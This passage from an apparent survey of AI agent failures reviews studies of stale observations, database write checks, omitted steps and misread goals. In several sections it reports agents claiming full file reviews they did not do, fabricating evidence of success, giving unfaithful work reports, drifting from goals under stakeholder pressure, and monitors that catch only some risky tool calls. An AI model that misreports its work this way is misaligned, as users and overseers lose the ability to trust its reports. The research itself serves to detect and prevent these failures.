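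1 − e^(−g/600).

If a value changes at random once every ten minutes on average, the chance that it has changed by the time an agent acts on it is about 1.7% when the agent read it ten seconds earlier and 99.8% when the agent read it an hour earlier. Reading the value again just before acting greatly reduces this chance, but some chance remains unless there is no delay between reading and acting.

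### How many tasks leave a gap

Lilienthal and Hong built a test called TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings, each with a reference sequence of tool calls. They removed the tasks about prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in the agent's input) and those with fewer than two calls, which left 66. They then searched the sequences by hand for an earlier call that reads something and a later call that assumes it is unchanged, and found this pattern in 56 of the 66. These 56 tasks could go wrong in this way, but the count doesn't measure how often agents get them wrong.

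They tried three remedies, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor halted the agent when it was about to make a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had labelled the risky pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the exposed reference sequences and only 14% of the exposed sequences that the agent itself planned.
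- Fusing two tools into one, so that the model does no thinking between the two calls, shortened the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs counted as exposed fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, since the researchers had found 55 exposed plans by hand. It probably includes only the runs that the monitor flagged, because a monitor that detects 14% of 55 exposed plans would flag about 8 of the 66 tasks, or 12%.

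Fusing tools had by far the largest effect, but it works only for pairs of calls that need no judgement between them. A fused tool could check that Thursday at three is free and then move the review, but it couldn't decide whether the client's reply amounts to agreement.

### Pages that change while the agent is thinking

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 short tasks. Nine tasks used pages the researchers built, and five used live sites such as Amazon, Yahoo Finance and Google Sheets. In each task, something on the page can change while the agent works out its next step.

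| What changes | Example | Tasks | Agents that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Content | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, and the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes click on an element of the page, such as a particular link, instead of a point on the screen. If the link moves, the agent still clicks on it. This doesn't help with the ticket, because the "buy" button is still the right one and only the price has changed.

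The researchers scheduled the changes on their own pages and chose live sites that update often. The results therefore show what agents do when a page changes at a bad moment, but are weak evidence of how often that happens.

The researchers then added a check to one of the agents. While the model is planning, a small program in the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. Just before the click, the software looks at this record and cancels the click if there were any changes. Without the check, the agent went wrong in all 14 tasks, and adding a prompt instruction to be careful about page updates made no difference. With the check, it didn't go wrong in any of ten runs of each task. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

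About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the click, compared with around ten seconds of planning. Browsers have no general way to freeze a page while outside software checks it and clicks. When the researchers timed changes to fall near the end of the planning, two or three runs in 1,000 still went wrong.

Another drawback is that the check cancels the click after any change it monitors, even an irrelevant one. A refreshed advertisement can therefore stop a click on an unrelated button and leave the task unfinished.

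### When the new decision is out of date too

If the model is run again on the new screen after an action is cancelled, the second decision takes about as long as the first, and the screen may change again in the meantime. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured this with tasks such as clicking on a moving balloon. They compared three responses to a change on the screen: keeping the original action, running the model again, and updating only the click position or the typed code from a newer screenshot. Each figure below is the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

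| What happens on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The balloon jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

In the first row, the original click was still good enough, but running the model again produced a click that failed. The second run added as much as 6.1 seconds. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second because ordinary code did it without the model.

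A calendar agent could divide the work in the same way. The model decides to move the review to the first slot on Thursday afternoon when everyone is free, and code finds that slot at the moment of the call. This works only while the decision itself remains right. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reverses, and the agent needs to take a different action rather than just use a new value. Similarly, if the client withdraws consent, the agent shouldn't move the review to any slot.

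A newer screenshot also can't help with a change that happens after the agent has committed to an action. In two of Chen and Wang's runs, the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the screenshot, and a notification disappeared in between. In one run it disappeared before the agent had committed to the click, so a newer screenshot could have prevented the error. In the other it disappeared while the click was on its way.

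### Checking at the moment of writing

When the agent's own software runs a check, some time always passes before the action reaches the other system. The system that stores the record can remove this gap by checking and writing in a single step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several such checks in a test called ShiftGuard.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, which here means making a saved copy of some data the one that others use. When the agent reads the record, the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, and the record is at version 17. The database raises the version number whenever anyone changes the record. The agent's software could protect the promotion in four ways:

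1. **Re-reading.** The software reads the record again, confirms that the snapshot still has a pass, and then writes. A change can still arrive between the second read and the write.
2. **A version number with a conditional write.** The software keeps the number 17 from the first read and tells the database to write only if the version is still 17. The database tests the condition and writes in one operation.
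3. **A lock.** The software locks the record, reads it, checks it, writes and releases the lock. Anyone else who wants to change the record has to wait.
4. **A predicate check.** The software tells the database to write only if the facts that make the promotion safe still hold. A predicate is a condition that is either true or false.

In simplified form, the second and fourth look like this:

```sql
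-- Version check
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'S-12' AND version = 17;

-- Predicate check
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'S-12' AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK';
```

If the condition fails, the database changes nothing, and the software can report that it blocked the action. The two checks give different results when the record has changed in a way that doesn't matter.

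| Change before the write | Version afterwards | Is promotion still safe? | Version check | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor adds a note to the record | 18 | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| The snapshot fails a new validation | 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks |
| A monitoring tool writes a note elsewhere | 17 | Yes | Allows | Allows |

The version check treats the audit note and the failed validation alike because it compares only version numbers, and the number is 18 in both cases.

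Lyu and colleagues call any change of version a version conflict, and call it a decision conflict if it also removes the justification for the action. Suppose an agent has proposed an £80 refund under a £100 limit and is waiting for approval. If someone corrects the customer's name or lowers the limit to £90, there is a version conflict but the refund is still justified. If someone lowers the limit to £50 or has already paid the refund, there is also a decision conflict.

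### What each check blocked

ShiftGuard pairs harmful changes with harmless ones for 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. The main test, on the PostgreSQL database, tried each check on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 runs with no change. ShiftGuard placed each change at the worst moment for the check, for example between the second read and the write.

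| Check | Unsafe writes, all runs | Harmless changes that led to a block | Runs that ended safely with the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Re-reading | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| No change anywhere in the database | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Same version of the record | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
| Predicate check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The version check blocked every harmful change, but it also blocked four in five harmless ones. It let through the remaining fifth because those changes were to other records. The last column includes some runs in which the other writer had already produced the right result.

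Re-reading did no better than having no check, but only because of when the changes arrived. When Zheng and colleagues let changes arrive at random while the agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds, agents that re-read made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. With 16 other programs making mostly harmful changes, agents with no check made unsafe writes in 66.0% of attempts. For a low-stakes action such as moving a meeting, re-reading may well be enough.

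A version check needlessly blocks more attempts when more of the changes are harmless. In the busiest of the random tests, it needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when seven-tenths were. At the higher share, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the predicate check and 33.5% with the version check.

The lock did best in the main test because it made the other writer wait until the agent finished writing. But the software took the lock only after the model had decided what to do. Locking the calendar for four hours while the client considers Thursday would stop everyone else from using it.

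Version checks also depend on where the version number comes from. If the model has to write the version it saw into its call, it may write 18 instead of 17. If a harmful change then raises the version to 18, the numbers match and the database accepts the call. Across three small open models, this led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Most came from Phi-4-mini, which miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. When the surrounding software stored the number instead, there were no unsafe writes.

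### Facts that the check leaves out

A predicate check covers only the facts that a developer thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their predicates did not cover, such as an expired approval or a newer snapshot that someone else had promoted. The predicate check let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped three of them, because those three changed the record itself and so raised its version. The version check is blunt, but it can catch a change that nobody anticipated.

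Neither check stopped the two dangers that arose in other tables. One was that a program could delete an unused file just after a new job had started to refer to it. Adding "and no job refers to this file" to the condition for deletion worked if the database had already saved the reference. It failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still adding the reference, because the database tested the condition against data from before the reference was saved. The problem disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

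Checking that a fact is still current is even harder when another system stores it. When ShiftGuard's software requested permission from a separate service and then wrote to the database, 9.1% of writes were unsafe, because permission could lapse between the two steps. Lyu and colleagues describe the same problem with the refund limit. If a policy system stores the limit, lowering it doesn't change the version of the customer's order, so a version check on the order will still pass. They recommend refusing an irreversible action unless the system that carries it out can also check the limit, or a mechanism such as a reservation guarantees that the limit will hold.

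The ATR system combines version checks with tests of specific conditions. When a version changes, it tests only the conditions that depend on the changed data. If nobody has written a precise test for that data, ATR calls for a new plan or blocks the action. It gave the intended result in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeated just 15 cases, using rules the developers had written themselves. This shows the method can work when the rules are complete, though finding the rules is the harder part.

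A block is most useful when it comes with a reason. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different messages in cases where a harmful change had led to a block and no retry could be safe.

| What the message contained | Models that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
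| A required condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The database would have blocked these retries too, so they would have wasted time but done no damage. A system without such a check would have carried them out.

### Whether agents look again

An agent could avoid many of these errors by returning to the source before it acts. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested whether agents do this in two simulated office tasks. In the first, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the clinic moves the session to another location after the agent has seen the original one. In the second, it approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes before the approval. The right amount is

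approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, the agent should approve $800 if the limit is $1,000, but only $600 if the limit has dropped to $600. The experiment varied what the agent was shown just before it confirmed.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | A reminder and a link to the source | The current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
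| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 went back to the policy unprompted but almost never went back to the clinic's page. One likely reason is that the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions didn't indicate that anything might change. The numbers are small, and the relevant value changed in every run, so they aren't everyday error rates. Still, the reminder's weak effect is consistent with the failure of the prompt warning in the browser study. In the clinic task, showing the agent the current value worked far better than telling it to look it up.

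### Old results and plans in the agent's context

An agent's context window holds both old and new results, and a file listing from an hour ago looks the same as one from a minute ago. The agent's own actions can also make a result outdated. If it moves a launch review from Wednesday to Thursday, an earlier search result in its context will still show the review on Wednesday. The agent's understanding of what a second agent has been told can go out of date in the same way.

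Plans go out of date too. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) tested models on 227 tasks in which a change partway through upsets the original plan. For example, prices change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight, so it has to compare them again. One of the three recurring errors was "stale-state execution", in which the agent carries on as if nothing had changed. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. That score also reflects other errors, such as mistaking the cause of the change, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes the same tendency in older models, which often overlooked an unexpected change and kept to their original strategy.

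An agent that misreads a result can behave much like one acting on a stale observation, but its belief was never true. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that believes it has opened Mark Johnson's profile and edits another user's, because a slow page is still showing that user. In another example, a command fails for lack of permission and the agent continues as though it had worked. Checking the current state before the next step would expose either error.

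*Aegis* (2025) proposes that whenever a tool call changes an agent's current state, the tool's reply should include the new state so the agent doesn't lose track of it. For the launch review, `move_event` would return "Launch review, now Thursday 10 December, 15:00" instead of "Success". The agent then has the new time in its latest result, but it won't find out if a colleague moves the meeting again later.

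## Steps left out without notice

An omitted step leaves no wrong message for a local check to reject. Suppose the client has agreed to Thursday at three, and the agent moves the launch review and replies, "The meeting has moved and everyone knows," without ever writing to the attendees. Every entry in its trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, passes:

| Entry in the trace | Rule | Verdict |
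|---|---|---|
| A call to `find_events` | Fits the schema | Accepted |
| A call to `move_event` | Fits the schema | Accepted |
| The reply to the user | Is text | Accepted |

The `send_message` tool has a schema too, but the software applies it only when a call arrives.

To detect an omitted step, a check needs some statement of what should have happened. That could be the agent's plan, a list of required steps or a description of the expected end state, such as a message in every attendee's inbox. Comparing the plan with the trace finds only steps that the agent planned but didn't carry out. If the task requires telling the attendees but the agent never planned to, the check passes as long as the agent carried out the steps it did plan.

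Omissions take several forms, and each needs a different comparison.

| Form | In the launch-review example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Required step never planned | The plan ends with the move | The user's request, or a list of required steps |
| Planned step skipped | The plan includes telling the attendees, but the agent stops after the move | The plan and the trace |
| Loop stopped early | The agent writes to five of the eight attendees | The attendee list and the trace |
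| Verification not run | The agent never checks that the move took effect | A list of required checks and the trace |
| False completion report | The agent says everyone knows | The report and the trace |

An end-state check can reveal the first three. It can't reveal a skipped verification, because looking at a calendar doesn't change it.

### Missing security measures in code that passes its tests

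An agent repairing code sometimes leaves out a security measure that the tests don't cover. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The tasks came from two datasets chosen for security. In one, the task is to write secure versions of insecure code, and the other contains known vulnerabilities from real projects.

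The 1,030 usable traces went through four tests:

1. Does the code parse?
2. Does it pass the available functional checks?
3. Does Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, find a serious one?
4. Does the code score 15 or more on a scale of how easily an attacker could exploit it?

The researchers treated code as a possible silent failure if it passed the first two tests but raised an alarm on the third or fourth. They reviewed 252 candidates by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

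| Type | What the agent did | All | Multi-agent | Single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a security measure that the task called for | 82 (48.2%) | 54 (47.0%) | 28 (50.9%) |
| Introduction | Added a new vulnerability | 52 (30.6%) | 41 (35.7%) | 11 (20.0%) |
| Inadequacy | Added a defence that an attacker can get around | 36 (21.2%) | 20 (17.4%) | 16 (29.1%) |

In one case, an agent was supposed to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but did not remove the unsafe call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

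About half of the omissions (42 of 82) left a dangerous call in the code, where a scanner with fixed rules can find it. In 22 cases an entire security control was missing, which is harder to detect because there may be no dangerous code to find. The study probably undercounts these cases, since its automatic tests work largely by matching dangerous code. The 22 it found averaged only 5.8 on the exploitability scale.

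Most of the 54 omissions in the multi-agent systems began before the coding stage, with 22 first appearing in the planner's output and another 22 in the architect's design. In one case, the planner divided a task into reading a file and formatting the response but didn't mention restricting users to a safe folder. The engineer agent followed the plan, and the reviewer agent approved the code after checking only that it worked.

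Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rarely flagged the problem in the confirmed cases. However, the study collected only flaws that reached the final code, not those a reviewer caught in time, so it can't measure how often reviewers help.

Omissions made up a similar share of failures in multi-agent frameworks (47.0%) and single-agent ones (50.9%). All seven frameworks, four of them multi-agent, attempted the same 150 tasks, and omissions appeared in about 9% of multi-agent runs and 6% of single-agent runs. Extra roles didn't prevent omissions here, though the frameworks differ in other ways too. The failures were also concentrated. On 26 of the 150 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same kind of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures.

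Reusable instructions can also lead to omissions. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined 125 failures caused by "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. In 36 of them, the agent left out something the task required, such as a validation or a dependent step. The paper recommends separating mandatory requirements from examples and defaults when writing skills.

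### Skipped verification

An agent can skip a check and still produce the correct result. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer who wants to cancel two of her seven reservations. The agent cancels the correct two but never reopens them to confirm. The benchmark gives it full marks because the final database is correct. AgentPex, the paper's tool, extracts rules from the agent's instructions, predicts a plan from the customer's request, and flags the missing confirmation. The omission did no harm here, but if the cancellation tool had reported success without cancelling anything, the agent would not have detected the failure.

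AgentPex found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs that received full marks. Most of the violations it counted for that model were minor ones, in which a message combined text with a tool call. It also counted 30 skipped verifications. More seriously, o4-mini made account changes seven times without the required identity check.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes that a benchmark reported for three models. These percentages cover more than skipped steps, because the violations include false statements about company policy.

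Skipped checks also contribute to outright failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. For each run, annotators identified the error that decided the outcome. In 3.7% of runs, that error was acting before doing basic verification, and in 14.9% it was ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. The largest category, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption, so skipped checks probably played a part in more than 3.7% of the failures.

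One agent ran a command to enter a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. It got its first error 21 steps later, when it tried to save the work to the project. Printing the name of the current folder would have exposed the mistake at once.

Checks also have to come before a run is beyond recovery. In 28% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks after that point.

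Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could tell from a run's opening steps that it would fail. Given only the task's name, this monitor caught 3% of the failures caused by ignored requirements. Given the task's core requirements as well, it caught 22%. The requirements made little difference for failures caused by the environment, which tend to show in the agent's behaviour (38% caught without them, 42% with them). A list of requirements therefore helps most with errors that leave no other sign.

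### Loops that stop early

When a user asks an agent to review 40 files, a program can compare the list of files with the agent's trace to find any it skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* for twelve models on five review tasks, including a security audit. The files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent or any of its subagents had seen at least one line unique to that file.

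Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns below cover only those incomplete runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
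| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that claimed a full review without opening every file missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the material, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

In a separate test on six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate to subagents increased the share of complete reviews. But when a review remained incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are too high to apply to short, everyday requests.

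### Reports of work not done

False reports are common in real coding sessions too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Some of these claims concerned technical causes or miscounted items, so the figure isn't a rate of omitted steps. The paper also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was.

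One agent in that set merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The user's pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) still lacked the work. The agent did run the tests and upload the work, but neither step was evidence that the work had reached the pull request.

Developers notice some of these reports. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work, and 22.58% involved an inaccurate report of its status. That share grew over time, although episodes of all kinds became less frequent. The count excludes false reports that nobody questioned.

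An agent may make a false report after the task has gone wrong. In the command-line study, agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents in simulated customer service claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed airline and retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. The simulated telecom customer could check the system's state independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the run ended. Because only the telecom setting had such a customer, other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

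Reading the agent's closing message is a poor way to catch a false report. Advani asked five older models to tell false successes from real ones. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the task was complete.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra break each report into claims and check every claim against the trace, guided by their list of common discrepancies. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 59.7% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

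An end-state check can miss a false report. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. One agent apologised for the error, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later obtained permission and completed the delivery, so the automatic grader, which looked only at the final state, gave both full reward. Training a model on such rewards does not encourage accurate reporting.

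*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests requiring a test record for every claim that something was "tested", and preventing the agent from finishing until all required checks are complete. For the launch review, the software could withhold the agent's statement that "everyone knows" until the trace contains a successful `send_message` call for each attendee.

### Steps that nobody listed

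This safeguard covers only the steps on the list. If the launch review also has a room booking that neither the user nor the developer mentioned, the agent can notify all eight attendees, pass the check and still leave them without a room on Thursday. AgentPex has the same limit by design, because it extracts only the rules that the instructions state explicitly, to avoid inventing requirements.

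A list can also be too coarse to catch incomplete work. In 17.8% of the file reviews where agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the lines. A rule that requires an email to each attendee would accept the message in Chavan's test whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Even a complete list will not reveal an omission if the check against it fails. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, a new daily job was tested, registered and deployed but never ran, because the last step, adding it to the scheduler, depended on someone remembering to do it. The job was in the registry, so software could have detected that it was missing from the schedule. But the program that compared the two searched for only one of two possible warnings, and another program reported success even when the scheduler had rejected an update. The job left no log because it never started.

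Using the agent's own plan as the checklist is convenient, but any step the planner omitted will also be missing from the checklist. In the file-reading case from Bai and colleagues, the plan never mentioned a safe folder, so the engineer's code would have passed a check against the plan.

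## Correct actions towards a misread goal

A user asks, "Would Thursday at 3 work for the launch review with Alex?" The agent confirms that everyone is free, moves the review to Thursday at three and tells all eight attendees. The user only wanted to know whether the move was possible, and now has to write to eight people to undo it. The agent found the right review, used current information and completed every step of its plan, but it misread the question as a request to move the review.

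As before, K(m, w, g) means that message m is correct in world state w for the user's goal g. Let g′ be the goal that the agent's plan serves. The run contains a misread goal, and no other error, when

K(m, w, g′) = true for every message m, and K(m, w, g) = false for at least one.

Here the user's goal g is to learn whether Thursday works, and the agent's misreading g′ is to hold the review on Thursday. The calendar search is correct for both goals, but the call to `move_event` is correct only for g′.

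### Was the plan right?

An agent can make the same unwanted call even when it understands the request. For example, it may plan to check Thursday and report back, but then move the review anyway. Barke and colleagues distinguish the two errors by whether the plan was correct.

| The agent's plan | What it did | Was the plan right? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Thursday and report back | Moved the review | Yes | Failure to follow the plan |
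| Check Thursday, then move the review | Moved the review | No | Misread goal |

Comparing the plan with the trace reveals the error in the top row but not the error in the row below, where the plan and trace match. The comparison also requires a record of the plan. If the agent didn't write one, an annotator has to infer it, and the trace may fit both rows equally well.

A tool call that moves a review contains the action but not the reason for it, so the call alone can't show whether anyone wanted the review moved. Finding out requires reading what the user wrote or asking the user.

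### Four ways to reach the wrong goal

The question about Thursday was clear, but the agent misread it. Something similar happens in real coding work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. They read the 50 sessions that a model had rated least successful and found that one of the most common failures was work entirely unrelated to the request. Because these sessions were chosen for their low ratings, they don't indicate how often this happens overall.

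Other requests have several reasonable readings, and the agent picks one without asking. "Sort out the launch review for Thursday" could mean moving the meeting or preparing an agenda. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

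A goal can also drift during a long run. An agent that sets out to find a time that suits the client may, after twenty messages from attendees about their own diaries, end up choosing the time that suits the attendees. An early study of this effect, *Technical Report* (2025), found some tendency to drift in every agent it tested. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. Drift at each step is

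0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and T is the total. A fund with $80 of its $100 in profitable stocks and $20 in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted substantially. Several others drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. Some of the measured drift may have come from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini reliably kept to the profit goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

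In the remaining case, the agent follows the request too literally. Suppose the user asks for a launch review in the first slot when all eight attendees are free, and that slot is two days after the launch. The agent books it, although the review presumably has to come before the launch. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) describes a milder example. A simulated user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The answer met three of the four requirements on the grader's list, but the user rated it two out of five and complained about the list of options.

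### Why later checks tend to agree

After moving the review, a careful agent might read the calendar again, find the review on Thursday at three and confirm that all eight messages went out. Both checks pass because the agent derived them from the same misreading as the plan. A second agent that reviews the run against the plan will approve it too. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that an ambiguous goal leaves the criteria for completion unknown, so an agent that doesn't ask has to supply its own.

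In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of this problem. They took research questions from three benchmarks and removed details that real users often leave out, such as the period or the exact technical term. In one question, "COX-2 inhibitors" became "enzyme inhibitors". Three research agents answered the complete and the vague versions, and a judge model graded both sets of answers against the complete question.

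When a question was missing its scope or technical terms, the agents' answers covered significantly less of what the user needed in most comparisons. But in the two agents whose citations the researchers could test, the share of cited sources that supported their claims did not change significantly. With every removable detail gone, that share rose by 0.45 percentage points for one agent and fell by 2.14 for the other. A reader who checked the citations would therefore find little sign that the report was about the wrong thing. The agents did not write these citation checks, so the study is not a direct test of whether a misreading carries over into an agent's own tests.

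A check written by someone else can also test for the wrong goal. Li and colleagues had a model play 44 different people and rephrase 74 web tasks in their words. One simulated user asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user gave it five out of five, but the benchmark recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer. Stops that the user had requested account for 11.2% of the 1,230 cases in which a rephrased request scored lower than the original.

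### Experiments with clarifying questions

The obvious remedy is to ask the user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps in coding. A model wrote a shorter, vaguer version of each of 500 software issues. Six models, all now old, then attempted the issues in three conditions: with the full text, with only the short text, and with the short text plus a simulated user who could answer questions using the full text.

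When the models had to ask questions, success rose by up to 74% compared with the short text alone. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its score on the full issues, reaching 89% of it. Much of the missing information was technical, such as code and error messages, so the gain doesn't come only from clarifying goals.

The models almost never asked questions unless they were required to. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that agents rarely stop to ask in real sessions, where developers interrupt them in 4.5% of turns. In another test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the full or the short text and told it that asking questions was critical to success.

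| Model | Failed to ask about a short issue | Asked about a full issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked questions about nearly every issue and Qwen about none, so neither distinguished complete issues from incomplete ones. For some models, the instruction had more effect on how often they asked questions than on how well they identified when questions were needed.

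The timing of a question also matters, and Gulati and colleagues measured its effect separately from the decision to ask. They removed one piece of information from each task, then supplied it at a fixed point in the run as a message from the user. They tested four models on 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks, with more than 6,000 runs in total. The table gives results for the benchmark where timing had the clearest effect. Each figure is the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

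| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Runs on this benchmark take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action. Clarifying the goal at that point recovered almost all of the lost success, but clarifying it 30% of the way through recovered only a quarter. The samples are small, with at most 28 task-model pairs per column.

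Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information, then

value of clarification at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

Once 60% of an agent's work depends on the wrong goal, an answer that corrects the goal is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo earlier actions. That is only partly true of a calendar agent, which can move a review back to its original time but can't unsend eight messages.

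In one example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's shares to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent assumes Apple and adds it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that too, without removing Apple.

Models that can choose when to ask for clarification of a goal tend to ask too late. In another 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

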